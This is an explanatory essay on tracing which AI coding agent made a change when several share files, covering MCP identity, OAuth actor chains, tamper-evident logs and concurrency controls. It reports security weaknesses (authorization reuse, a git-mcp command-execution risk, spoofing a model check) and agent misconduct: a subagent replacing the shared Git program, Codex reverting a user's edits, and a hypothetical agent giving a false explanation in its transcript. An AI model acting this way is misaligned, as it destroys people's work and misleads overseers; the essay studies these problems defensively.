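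*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) presents guidance from Idaho National Laboratory for TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through materials in fusion power plants and follows a nuclear industry quality standard. Under this guidance, the human developer is the author and bears full accountability. Each commit must state how much AI was involved and in what way, and the repository must hold a readable log of the AI interactions. An independent human must review the work, and an agent's review cannot replace that.

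Automated checks reject contributions that lack the required information. This catches forgotten entries, which were part of the kernel's problem, but it doesn't verify that the entries are true. Bhave and colleagues tried the guidance while developing two new test cases for TMAP8. A small team under a strict standard can probably keep such records, but it is much less clear that thousands of kernel contributors working for different employers would.

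Naming a person as the author also does not show that the person decided anything. The kernel's rule assigns responsibility in advance, whether or not the contributor reads the code. Approvals at Bashi AI also carried a person's name, and Manji cannot say which of them a person decided.

In the client.py example, Dana answers for the new function because B committed it under Dana's account. A marker naming B's product would at least show a colleague that a transcript might exist, and a session identifier would show which one to open. Neither would lead to A, because the commit contains nothing that A wrote.

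## The agent that acted and the tool that carried out the change

The *actor* behind a change is the agent or person that decided what the change would be. In the client.py example, A was the actor for version 1 and B for version 2, but F, the executor, wrote both to the file. The records closest to the file usually identify only the executor, so an investigator has to trace the request from F back to the session that sent it.

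### Caller information in an MCP request

An operating system controls access to a file by checking the account a program runs under. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, local servers run with the same privileges as the client, so F can do whatever Dana's own programs can. If Dana's computer kept a log of file writes, it would list F's process and Dana's account for every save, but not A or B.

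In the example, one F serves both agents. If each session started its own copy of F instead, Dana could match a write to a copy and the copy to a session. But Model Context Protocol guidance discourages clients from tying the life of a server process to one conversation.

F receives the requests, but little in them distinguishes A from B. Each request's ID only has to differ from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, so A and B can both send a request numbered 7. The client name and version identify only a product. MCP's designers intend them for display, logging and debugging, and recommend against using them for security decisions.

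A harness could add a session identifier to the metadata field in MCP requests, which accepts developers' own entries. The harness would set the identifier, so a model could not change it just by writing different text. If F logged the identifier with each write, Dana could tell A from B in ordinary use. But any other program that can reach F could also send A's identifier.

Whether F can verify anything about the sender depends on the connection. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and the rules differ for local and remote servers:

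- A local server usually communicates over *stdio*, the standard text channels between a program and whatever started it. It should not follow MCP's authorization rules, and should take credentials from its environment instead. Individual requests then contain no proof of who sent them.
- A remote server communicates over HTTP and should use OAuth, a standard that lets an application access someone's data without having their password. The client sends an access token with every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and intended for that server.

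A valid token shows that a client may act for a *resource owner*, the person whose data the server protects, but it does not identify a session. A and B could both send tokens that Dana granted to the same product.

MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to link calls must do so another way. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) recommends that the server issue an identifier, called a *handle*, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. F could issue a different handle to each agent session and log it with every write. However, MCP's security guidance prohibits servers from treating a handle as proof of identity, and suggests tying it to the authenticated user. This would stop a stranger from using A's handle but would not stop B, which works for the same user.

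### How servers treat different callers

Huang and colleagues measured a related security weakness, which they call *caller identity confusion*. A server obtains permission during one caller's request, then lets other callers use it without checking who they are. One Slack server in the study logs in once with a powerful token and then reads or posts messages for any program that can reach it. Slack receives the same valid credentials every time, so its records cannot show which caller made a request.

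The researchers built a checker that examines a server in three steps:

1. It finds the places in the code where an incoming tool request starts to run something. Developers register tools in different ways, and the checker recognises seven patterns.
2. It follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as writing a file or running a command. Along the way, it looks for an authorization check that applies to the current caller.
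3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the checker runs the server and sends it requests. A call that succeeds without any new authorization suggests that the server is reusing an old one.

Huang and colleagues report 92.3% recall for authorization detection on Python servers and 90.1% on JavaScript and TypeScript servers, with false positive rates below 5%.

They ran the checker on 6,137 servers and classed 2,846 of them (46.4%) as insecure because authorization was missing, cached or reused. Adding up the study's figures for each category of server gives this breakdown:

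| Result | Servers |
|---|---|
| Correct authorization on each call | 2,554 |
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result cached for later calls | 242 |
| Checks while running, but with shared state or incomplete coverage | 1,639 |

The last three rows add up to more than 2,846, presumably because one server can offer several tools with different faults. The secure and insecure servers total 5,400, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the servers with a verdict, 52.7% were insecure.

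Developer tools are about as likely to be insecure as the study's servers overall when both rates are calculated the same way. Huang and colleagues single them out as particularly concerning because 52% are insecure, compared with 46.4% overall, but the 52% leaves out servers without a verdict, while the 46.4% includes them. Developer tools are still by far the largest group and the servers most likely to edit code.

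The 46.4% figure measures failures of authorization, which determines whether a caller may do something, rather than attribution, which determines who did it. A server with no access checks could still log a session identifier with every write, while a server in the secure group could check Dana's token on every call and still be unable to distinguish A from B. The share of servers that cannot identify a session is probably higher than 46.4%, since MCP has no standard field for one, but the study did not measure it.

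The security finding may overstate how insecure local servers are. The checker's third step runs local and remote servers through the same proxy, as if both were reachable in the same way. The checker could therefore classify a local server as insecure for following MCP's advice to leave out the authorization rules, even if only one client can reach it.

In one of the study's attack examples, a server called `git-mcp` passes the caller's arguments straight to Git without checking who sent them. Huang and colleagues worried that an attacker could use Git's settings to run arbitrary commands. The server also makes attribution harder when the callers are harmless, because by default all their commits have the same author name.

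### The confused deputy

Programs that act for others but with their own permissions caused trouble long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run the company's compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and when a user named that file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

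*Confused Deputy*, a set of notes on the story, explains that the compiler's authority came from two sources. It ran with the user's permissions, and the system also gave it permission to write in the directory. The user could not have written to the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and it did not distinguish between the two kinds of permission.

Hardy's remedy was *capabilities*, each of which combines a reference to a file with the permission to use it. A user would have to hand over a capability for the output file instead of just typing its name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no such capability for it.

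F could become a confused deputy in the same way. If Dana wanted A to edit only the project's tests, F would still write to `client.py` for A, because F has all of Dana's permissions. B's save is a different problem because B was allowed to edit `client.py`, so better access control would not have kept the 60 from disappearing. Capabilities would help Dana find out which session removed the 60 only if each session had its own capability, which would then work much like a separate login.

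(MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly. It describes a server that connects many clients to an outside service, where an attacker's client can exploit the consent that a user gave earlier for a legitimate one.)

Hardy's story also shows that the actor does not have to write the content. The compiler generated the debugging output, so the user may not have known what it would contain. But the user chose which file it would replace, and that choice caused the damage. A change therefore includes where the text goes as well as what it contains.

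### When a tool is more than an executor

One possible test is to send a server the same request twice, starting from the same files. If it writes the same bytes both times, the request determined the change and the server is only an executor. F passes this test when it saves a whole file. If B had sent 45 on line 12, for example, F would have written 45.

This makes B the actor for the 30 on line 12, although B was working on something else and probably paid no attention to the timeout. "Choice" here means only that B's output determined the result. An investigator who required B to have considered the timeout would find no actor, even though B's output put the 30 in the request.

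A formatter also passes, provided its version and settings stay the same. In version 3 of the example, F rewrapped B's function. If B asked F to run the formatter, B is the actor for the decision to reformat. If F formats every file automatically after a save, the actor is whoever set F up. In both cases, whoever chose the formatter's settings determined where the lines break. For most purposes, the formatter's name, version and settings are enough, because people rarely need to know the reason for a particular line break.

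Suppose instead that B writes a script that changes the timeout in 40 files, and runs it. The script is the executor and B is the actor for all 40 changes, including those in files that B never opened. If the script also gives each file a new random identifier, it writes different bytes on every run and so fails the test. Nobody would call it the actor, though, because generating a random number is not making a choice.

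The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose B asks a server to "add retries to client.py", and the server passes the request to its own language model, which writes the code. B set the goal, but the model decided how to write the code, much as a subagent would. If the server's developer fixes the model's random seed, or stores its answers and reuses them, the same request will produce the same bytes every time, even though a model wrote the code.

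A better test is to imagine replacing the server with another that also carries out the request correctly. If the second server would have to write the same text, the request determined the change. Any correct server would write the file that B sent to F, for example. But two correct servers could easily write different retry code, so something other than the request determined those details. The test depends on what counts as carrying out the request correctly, which is clear for "save this text" but less clear for "tidy this file".

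Servers with their own models may become harder to spot. In MCP, a server can use a feature called *sampling* to request text from a language model through the client, which can keep a record of the request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates sampling and suggests that servers call model providers directly. The client may then receive only the finished result, and B's transcript will show an ordinary tool call. Sampling still works for now, since the project's policy is to wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature.

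Some coding tools split an edit between two models. The main model writes a sketch of the new code, with placeholders for the parts of the file that should stay the same. A second model, often called an *apply model*, combines the sketch with the current file and writes the complete result.

Suppose B had worked this way and sent a sketch of the new function. The apply model would have received version 1, with 60 on line 12. If it copied that line correctly, the timeout would have stayed at 60, and B would be the actor for the only change. If it wrote 30 by mistake, the apply model would have determined the content of line 12, because nothing in B's sketch did. It would also have determined where the function went if the sketch did not show that.

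An apply model that runs once and returns text is not really an agent, because it does not call tools or act on their results. It can still determine part of a change, so a useful record would give its name and version alongside B's session. To find out whether B or the apply model was responsible for line 12, Dana would need the sketch and the file as it was before and after the edit.

### B's save in PROV

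PROV is a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its data model, W3C's *PROV-DM*, covers more than software, but it can describe a save to a file. Dublin Core lists its three basic types:

- An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as version 2 of `client.py`.
- An *activity* happens over time and acts on entities or with them, such as B's save.
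- An *agent* bears responsibility for an activity or for the existence of an entity.

PROV's term "agent" covers much more than AI agents. DDI Alliance's *Agent* defines it as something that bears "some form of responsibility", so Dana is an agent in this sense, and F can be one too.

One way to record B's save is to treat F as an agent that acted for B:

```
wasGeneratedBy(version2, save, -)
wasAssociatedWith(save, F, -)
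actedOnBehalfOf(F, B, save)
actedOnBehalfOf(B, Dana, save)
```

The save produced version 2, F was responsible for the save, F did it for B, and B was working for Dana. The dashes stand for optional details. The other way is to treat F as a thing that B used:

```
wasGeneratedBy(version2, save, -)
used(save, F, -)
wasAssociatedWith(save, B, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(B, Dana, save)
```

The two records differ in who is responsible for the save. W3C defines delegation as giving an agent authority and responsibility for an activity, while the agent it acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. F, B and Dana therefore share responsibility in the first record, but F has none in the second.

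The second record suits this case better because B's request determined every byte that F wrote. It also makes searches more useful. If Dana searched for the agents associated with changes to the project, records in the first style would return F for every file saved through it. Records in the second style still mention F, and Dana would need that information if F turned out to have a bug that damaged files. If F had called a language model to write the code, the record should list that model as an agent.

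In the first style, it is important to include the activity in `actedOnBehalfOf`. PROV makes it optional, but without it the record would show only that F acted for A and for B, not which of them requested each save.

PROV can also describe the script that edited 40 files. According to W3C's *Prov Mappings*, the link between an agent and an activity can include a *plan* that the agent intended to follow to reach its goals. Dana could write `wasAssociatedWith(run, B, script)` to record that B was responsible for the run and that the script was B's plan.

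Another relation, `wasDerivedFrom(version2, version0)`, would record that B had worked from an old copy. F could not have supplied this, because B's request contained only the file's path and its new text, so Dana would have to get it from B's transcript. PROV gives her a precise way to record what happened once she has found it out, but a valid PROV record can still be false.

### B's save in an OAuth token

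OAuth tokens can also list the parties behind a request. Suppose `client.py` is on a remote file store instead of Dana's disk, and the store accepts only requests with a valid token. B first sends F a token with these contents, among others:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "session-B" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) claim identifies the person the request is for. The `act` claim identifies the *current actor*, the party acting on the subject's behalf.

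F now needs access to the store. MCP prohibits F from simply passing on B's token. One reason in its security guidance is that the store's logs could then show the request as coming from someone other than the server that forwarded it. F can instead use *token exchange*, which the standard RFC 8693 defines, to trade B's token for a new one:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "file-server-F",
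    "act": { "sub": "session-B" }
  }
}
```

The current actor is now F, and B is listed in a nested claim as an earlier actor. OAuth's term "actor" is confusing here because the current actor is the party making the request, which in this case is only the executor.

Under RFC 8693, the store must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in this list are "informational only". So the store can refuse a request because of Dana or F, but not because B is in the nested claim. If Dana wants to let A but not B edit the file, F has to enforce this when it receives the first token, in which B is still the current actor.

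This restriction does little harm to attribution, because the store can still log B's name. The bigger problem is that the store has to rely on the token's issuer to have copied the earlier actors correctly, since RFC 8693 does not require a separate signature for each step.

The history may also be incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six ways to do this, some of which disclose only part of the chain. That may be good for privacy, but it could leave out B.

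The token also doesn't show that B is an agent and F is a tool, because both are just names in the same kind of field. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors. The March version proposes a new claim, `sub_profile`, to do this. Dana can already record in PROV that B used F.

For now, few of these details are likely to reach a tool server's log. Token exchange is not among the standards listed as the basis for MCP's authorization rules, so a server can follow the rules without it. Someone would also have to issue a separate identifier to each session. In the original example, F needs no token because it writes to Dana's own disk.

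### Logging the requester, model and tool separately

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a log that keeps these details apart. They designed it for agents from different organizations that send each other requests. A program outside the agent's model checks who is calling and whether the agent has its approved model, tools and instructions. It also checks each tool call and logs the ones it allows. If F's calls went through such a program, the entry for B's save would look like this:

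| Field | Content for B's save |
|---|---|
| Requesting agent | An identifier derived from B's public key |
| Model | The model that B was running |
| Time | When the call took place |
| Tool | `write_file` |
| Arguments | A hash of the path and the full text |

A *hash* is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. Someone reading the log cannot recover B's text from the hash, which protects private content. But if Dana still has B's transcript, she can hash the request it contains and check whether the result matches the hash in the log. If the transcript is gone, the log entry shows that B saved something, but not what it saved.

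Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry and a signature made with the organization's key. Nguyen and Husain tested whether they could alter the log without being caught. The program detected forged signatures and changes to every field in the table, but not the removal of entries from the end, because nothing records how long the log should be. Anyone with the organization's signing key could also write a different history that passes all the checks.

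The separate model field is useful only if it is accurate. In one experiment, Nguyen and Husain secretly replaced an agent's approved model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The replacement did the work normally, and without a check on the model, nothing stopped it in any trial. When the program compared the running model with the approved one, it stopped every attempt. However, the comparison relies on information from the machine that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that machine can make it report the approved model while running another.

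These experiments simulated eight organizations, with agents in roles such as admissions and financial aid. The agents read and wrote database records through tool calls, and none edited source code. The log format should be fairly easy to adapt to a file server, since writes there are also tool calls. It is less certain that a team could manage the keys, since each session would need one that no other session could use.

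The log also does not record who delegated work to whom, so an entry for a subagent's edit would not identify the session that assigned it. It has no hash of a tool's output either. This matters little for `write_file`, because the arguments already contain the complete new text. But if B asks a server to "add retries to client.py" and the server's own model writes the code, the entry contains a hash of the request and nothing about the code. Unless the server adds its own signed receipt to the result, Dana could prove what B asked for without knowing which model wrote the function.

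## Concurrent edits: conflicts, lost updates and the order of events

If F had logged every call with the right session, Dana would see a successful save by A and then one by B. The log would show which agent made each save, but not that B had never seen A's edit. To find that out, Dana would need to know what each agent had read before it wrote.

### Three ways for edits to collide

A *textual conflict* is the kind that Git detects when it merges branches. It can arise when both sides change the same lines in different ways, or when one side deletes a file that the other edits.

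A *semantic conflict* consists of edits that merge cleanly but break together. For example, A renames a function at the top of `client.py` while B adds a call to the old name 40 lines below. (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, treat code that fails to build as a separate category, but the attribution problem is the same.)

In a lost update, such as the loss of A's 60, Git has nothing to report.

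Each kind misleads an investigator differently. Whoever resolves a textual conflict is the actor for those lines, because they choose the final text, which may match neither side. In the semantic conflict, `git blame` shows B's commit beside the failing call, but the call was correct when B wrote it, and both edits caused the failure under the but-for test. After a lost update, the line under investigation may look as if nobody touched it.

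*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes collisions between agents working on long coding tasks. One subagent replaced two files in a shared output directory with versions that used a different module layout, and the main agent had to reconcile the mixture. In another run, a subagent created a file of test data and a second subagent replaced it, so the first carried on with the wrong data. In a third case, a subagent replaced the shared copy of the Git program, and later commands in that run used the modified one. An investigator would have reason to doubt any Git output from that run.

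### Which edit came first

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave the standard definition of order between separate programs in 1978. It uses messages instead of clocks. One event *happened before* another if any of these rules connects them:

- Both took place in the same program, and the program did one before the other.
- One was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from one to the other.

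Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. The client.py example has five events that matter:

1. F sends version 0 of the file to A and to B.
2. A asks F to change line 12 to 60.
3. F writes version 1.
4. B sends F the whole file, with 30 on line 12.
5. F writes version 2.

F made both writes, so event 3 happened before event 5. But the two requests, events 2 and 4, are concurrent, because B sent its request before receiving any message sent after A's. So B's save came after A's, but B chose its contents without knowing about A's save.

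The happened-before relation shows only which events could have influenced which others. If F had sent B a directory listing between events 3 and 4, a chain of messages would lead from A's request to B's, so A's request would have happened before B's even if the listing contained nothing about line 12. A more direct test for a lost update compares the version a writer read with the version its save replaced. These versions differ for B, which had read version 0 and replaced version 1.

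Clock times are a poor substitute. Suppose A and B run on different machines, and A's clock is five seconds fast. F writes A's edit at 10:00:00 and B's at 10:00:03. A's log records its edit at 10:00:05, so sorting the two logs by time puts A last. Dana would expect 60 on line 12 and could not explain the 30. On a single computer the logs share a clock, but a harness may record the time it received F's reply instead of the time of the write. Even perfect clocks would show only the order of the saves, not what B had read before its edit.

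Lamport also proposed a counter for each program. A program adds one to its counter at every event and includes the count in its messages. A program that receives a higher count moves its own counter past it. If one event happened before another in Lamport's sense, it always has a lower count, but a lower count does not prove that order.

A *vector clock* solves this by keeping a separate count for every participant. If one event's counts are all less than or equal to another's, and at least one is lower, the first event happened before the second. If each event has a higher count than the other for at least one participant, they are concurrent.

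Dana doesn't need anything that elaborate for one file server. F can number the versions of each file, and each save can include the number of the version it started from.

### How often agents' changes conflict

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories, again from the AIDev dataset. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as at least one other agent pull request in the same repository. A pull request can stay open for days after its agent has finished, so the agents were not necessarily editing at the same time. "Agent" here means a product, and only 0.5% of the 580,913 overlapping pairs involved two different products.

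To measure conflicts, they sampled 747 overlapping pairs, taking one pair per repository within each group so that busy projects would not dominate. They fetched both branches of each pair and had Git merge them in memory. The procedure worked for 716 pairs. Pairs from different products conflicted about twice as often as pairs from the same product, and the July paper treated this as a real difference between the groups.

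The same three researchers withdrew that interpretation in October. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), they compared the groups within the 60 repositories that had a usable pair of each kind.

| Pairs compared | Conflicts, same product | Conflicts, different products |
|---|---|---|
| All usable pairs | 119 of 601 (19.8%) | 48 of 115 (41.7%) |
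| Repositories with both kinds | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |

In 39 of the 60 repositories, the mixed-product pair and the same-product pair either both conflicted or both did not. Of the other 21, only the mixed pair conflicted in 15 and only the same-product pair in six. If mixing products made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078).

Some products' pull requests also conflict more often than others', even when both pull requests in a pair come from the same product. From those rates alone, Subramanian and colleagues would expect 37.4% of the mixed pairs to conflict, which accounts for about four-fifths of the raw gap. So the study does not establish that agents from different vendors conflict more, although 60 repositories are too few to rule it out.

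In 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two pull requests had not changed any of the same files, which is a more useful result for attribution. This can happen because a pull request lists changes from its own starting point, whereas a merge compares both branches with their last common ancestor. A branch that started later can contain other people's commits made since that ancestor. Subramanian and colleagues rebuilt 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly. The other 31 attempts failed for various reasons and were inconclusive.

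A conflict in `client.py` between two agents' branches therefore doesn't prove that both agents edited the file. One side could come from a commit that Dana made before the agent on that branch started.

These figures count only textual conflicts. They omit semantic conflicts that merge cleanly and lost updates in a shared directory, which never reach a merge, so the true collision rate is higher by an unknown amount.

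### Keeping A's edit and a record of it

There are several ways to prevent a lost update. Preserving A's 60 is a separate matter from preserving evidence that A wrote it.

| Remedy | Does the 60 survive? | What could link it to A? |
|---|---|---|
| Version check | Yes | F's log, if it records sessions |
| File claim | Only if B rereads the file after A finishes | A log showing that A held the file |
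| Separate worktrees | Yes, if both agents commit and Git merges | A's commit |
| Admission before writing | Yes, if all writes go through the system | A's stored proposal |
| Automatic merging in a shared document | Depends on how the system interprets B's save | An identifier attached to the edit |

#### Refusing an out-of-date save

With a version check, F would return a version number whenever an agent reads a file, and each save would have to include that number. B's save would include version 0, but the file would already be at version 1, so F would refuse it. B could then read the file again, add the function below the new line 12 and save successfully.

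This keeps the 60 but creates a new attribution problem. B's commit contains both A's edit and B's function, and `git blame` lists that commit for both. Dana needs F's log of accepted saves to tell them apart. F should also log refused saves, because a refusal is direct evidence that B had been working from an old copy.

STORM, a system described by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, applies a stricter check. It refuses a save if *any* file the agent has read has since changed. If S is the set of files an agent has read, each with the version it saw, a save is valid only when:

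observed version of g = current version of g, for every file g in S

This can catch some semantic conflicts. If B has read a file that defines a function and A then renames that function, STORM rejects B's next save, even to a different file. B receives the target file's current content, a list of the out-of-date files and, if the target has changed, a summary of the differences. STORM also briefly reserves the target file for B so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's work.

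Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 repositories in which agents write missing code and tests check the result. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of tests per repository, against 63.8% for agents in separate worktrees and 66.4% for a single agent. STORM also beat worktrees with the two other models in the study, but a single agent beat STORM with both on this measure. The check seems better than merging at the end, but it does not always make parallel work worthwhile.

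STORM's agents read and write files through its own file editor, and STORM can check only the reads made through that editor. Many coding agents also read files with shell commands. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that S-Bus, a system that reconstructs reads from network traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in its coding tests.

A check on save also misses agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read the first version of a ticket and passed a decision along before another agent rewrote it. The first agent never saved anything, so the system had nothing to refuse. Similarly, an agent could read version 0 of `client.py` and tell B that the timeout was 30, and F would have no save to check.

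STORM instructs agents to put a short comment above their code giving their name and the block's purpose. This gives Dana a clue in the file that a commit would preserve. But the agent writes the comment itself, and the name can stay there after someone else has rewritten the code below it.

#### Claiming a file

A version check can waste work, because an agent finds out that the file has changed only after generating an edit. With claims, an agent instead reserves a file before writing to it, and the system refuses a second claim until the holder releases the file.

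Claims alone do not prevent the loss in the example. Suppose A claims `client.py`, changes line 12 and releases the file. B then claims it and sends the copy it read earlier, which overwrites the 60 even though both agents followed the rule. To prevent this, B has to read the file again after claiming it.

In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), agents share a workspace that merges edits automatically. They use MCP tools to claim or release a file, post to a message log and see which files others hold. They are instructed to read existing files before writing. Claims are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file it has not claimed. Cho and Lee prefer this to strict locking because it lets one agent fix a fault in another's file, which happened in two of the six runs they examined.

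The log can show that A held `client.py` between two messages, which narrows the search, but it does not prove that A changed line 12 or that nobody else did.

In the main test, agents had to build a financial ledger with at least 15 files. A language model scored each result from 0 to 1. All the agents below ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents working separately, files combined afterwards | 12 | 0.456 |
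| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace, no claims or messages | 11 | 0.575 |
| Two agents in the full AgentRoom system | 14 | 0.669 |

AgentRoom's lead over combining the files afterwards was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but that baseline was unusually weak. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the baseline kept the one with the later timestamp, so the second agent's `server.ts` silently replaced the first agent's. Git would have reported a conflict if both branches had added different versions of that file. The comparison shows the harm in letting the latest timestamp win, but not that AgentRoom is better than an ordinary Git merge.

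The study also cannot separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the rest of the system. Removing the MCP tools but keeping the shared workspace and instructions gave an average of 0.588 over seven runs, which are too few to show a clear difference. Adding agents did not help. The average was 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

#### Separate worktrees

If A and B had separate worktrees, A could commit the change to line 12 on one branch and B could commit the new function on another. To merge them, Git would compare both branches with version 0. It would keep the 60, because only A's branch changed line 12, and take the function from B's branch.

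This is the best result of the five for anyone using ordinary Git tools. Even if both commits carry Dana's name, `git blame` shows different commits for line 12 and the function, and a marker in each commit could name its session. The benefit disappears if someone squashes both branches into one commit.

Worktrees don't prevent semantic conflicts. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that they keep files separate while agents work but don't establish that the planned changes are compatible. If B had designed its function around a 30-second timeout, the merge would still succeed.

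*Aegis OS* (2026) automates both the merge and a check on the result. Each agent works on its own copy, and the system records which version the copy started from. When an agent finishes, Aegis OS merges its changes with any that others have made since, provided they do not overlap. It can then run a test command before changing the real file. In the renamed-function case, the command fails and the agent gets the compiler's error message.

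The merged file may be a version that neither agent has seen. Agent A edited line 12 and agent B edited the function, but neither chose the combination. A useful record would therefore keep both agents' versions, the version they started from, and the merged result.

#### Admission before writing

In *ATM* (Huang, 2026), agents submit proposals instead of writing to shared files. Before any shared file changes, a program called the *broker* decides whether each proposal can go ahead. Another program, the *steward*, then makes the change.

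ATM divides files into units called *atoms*, such as a function or a configuration entry. An adapter for each language identifies which atoms a proposal reads and writes. The broker can then let two proposals proceed in parallel, combine them, make one wait or refuse direct application. Just before writing, the steward checks a hash to confirm that the file has not changed since the proposal.

The 60 would remain in the file whether B proposed only its new function or the whole file. The broker could combine the new function with A's change to line 12. A whole-file proposal would overlap with A's, so B would have to wait or submit something narrower. If it was based on version 0, it would also fail the steward's check once A's edit was in place.

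ATM suits attribution well because it separates the proposer from the writer. The steward performs every governed write, so a log of file operations would show only the steward for those writes, but the stored proposals can link each change to an agent. They can also show attempted changes that were never written to disk. Attribution still depends on reliable session identifiers and on agents not bypassing the steward. ATM allows direct writes to private work and does not cover separate copies of a repository.

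The evidence for ATM is early. It consists of a benchmark with 20 scenarios and 42 comparisons between modes of operation, three archived cases of agents working on the same file, and a three-week trial by an outside user. Huang presents this as evidence that the method is feasible, not that it outperforms other systems. There is too little evidence to show how often the adapters would miss a dependency in a large project.

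#### Shared documents that merge edits

*Conflict-free replicated data types*, or CRDTs, let several writers edit copies of one document at once. Writers send small operations, such as inserting a line at a particular place, and all copies end up identical even if the operations arrive in different orders. If A sends "replace 30 with 60" and B sends "insert this function", both edits survive.

But B sent a whole file, so the system has to infer which operations B intended. If it compares B's text with version 0, it finds only the new function. If it compares B's text with version 1, it also finds a change from 60 back to 30 and applies it, which undoes A's edit. A CRDT doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the operations it receives even if they were inferred incorrectly.

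CRDTs can attribute edits in unusual detail. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) uses a library that gives every operation an identifier and orders competing writes by a logical clock and a client ID. If each session has its own client ID and the system keeps the history, Dana could trace each character to the session that wrote it. But a file saved from the document contains only text, so Git would not receive any of this information.

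Pugachev ran CodeCRDT 600 times on six small web programming tasks, 300 times with agents working in parallel and 300 times in sequence. None of the runs had a merge failure. Parallel work ranged from 21.1% faster to 39.4% slower than sequential work, depending on the task.

The figures for semantic conflicts are much less reliable. The paper gives a preliminary rate of 5–10%, from a manual inspection of 60 runs, but the same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. No average of 20% and 80% can be as low as 10%, so either the figures measure different things or the paper contains an error. The paper is evidence that semantic conflicts occur, but not of how often.

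### When an agent finds changes it did not make

An agent can use a version check to detect that a file has changed, but it still has to decide whether to keep the change, undo it or ask someone.

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a sample prompt with rules for how its coding agent should handle changes it did not make. The agent must never revert them unless explicitly asked, "since these changes were made by the user". It should ignore changes in unrelated files and work with those in files it has recently edited. If it notices unexpected changes while working, it must stop immediately and ask the user what to do.

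These rules make sense for one agent and one person. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* that the agent had reverted files the user changed while it was working. This is a single report, but it shows the kind of damage the rules could prevent.

With two agents, the assumption about the user can be wrong. Suppose A rereads `client.py` after B's save and finds 30 on line 12. If A assumes that Dana changed it back, it will leave the 30 alone, and B's accidental change will stay in the file. A might also report that Dana had rejected the longer timeout, which would put a false explanation in the transcript. The rule about stopping would work better here, because Dana could say that she had not touched the file. But if every agent stopped whenever another one saved something, they would get little done in parallel.

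*Agent rules for git* (steipete, 2025), a developer's instructions for agents, assumes instead that other agents are often editing nearby files. It prohibits an agent from deleting their work to silence an error without explicit approval. An agent that is unsure about another's unfinished work must stop and coordinate. This is closer to Dana's situation, but to coordinate, an agent needs some way to find out who the other agent is.

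Early tests suggested that agents were bad at noticing and repairing an outdated view of a project. In *SyncMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call an agent *out of sync* when its beliefs about the code no longer match the code. They built test cases by rolling back one function in a working project to an older version that made a test fail. The agent then had up to 30 turns to repair the mismatch. It could investigate alone or, in some runs, ask a simulated colleague who knew the answer.

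The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered without help in 28.18% of cases on a 300-case sample. Agents spent less than 5% of their turns asking for help, even though help generally improved their results. These were 2024 models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The agents also had a failing test to warn them, which B did not.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by changing the code while the models worked. The researchers prepared small edits that looked plausible but conflicted with the task, and checked that each edit still caused a failure when combined with a known correct solution. When an agent reached the relevant code, the test system tried to apply the edit and sent a message attributing it to the user. It did this up to three times per run.

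Across nine models and 200 tasks, the average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The two strongest models handled the conflicts well. In 63.3% of failed runs, the conflicting code remained at the end. Some agents missed the change, some accepted it, and others replaced it without properly checking the result.

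An agent may be right to defer to a change when a message says the user made it. Tan and colleagues did not test changes made by another agent or changes that nobody explained. A study that varied only the stated source of the change would show whether agents give a person's changes more weight than another agent's.

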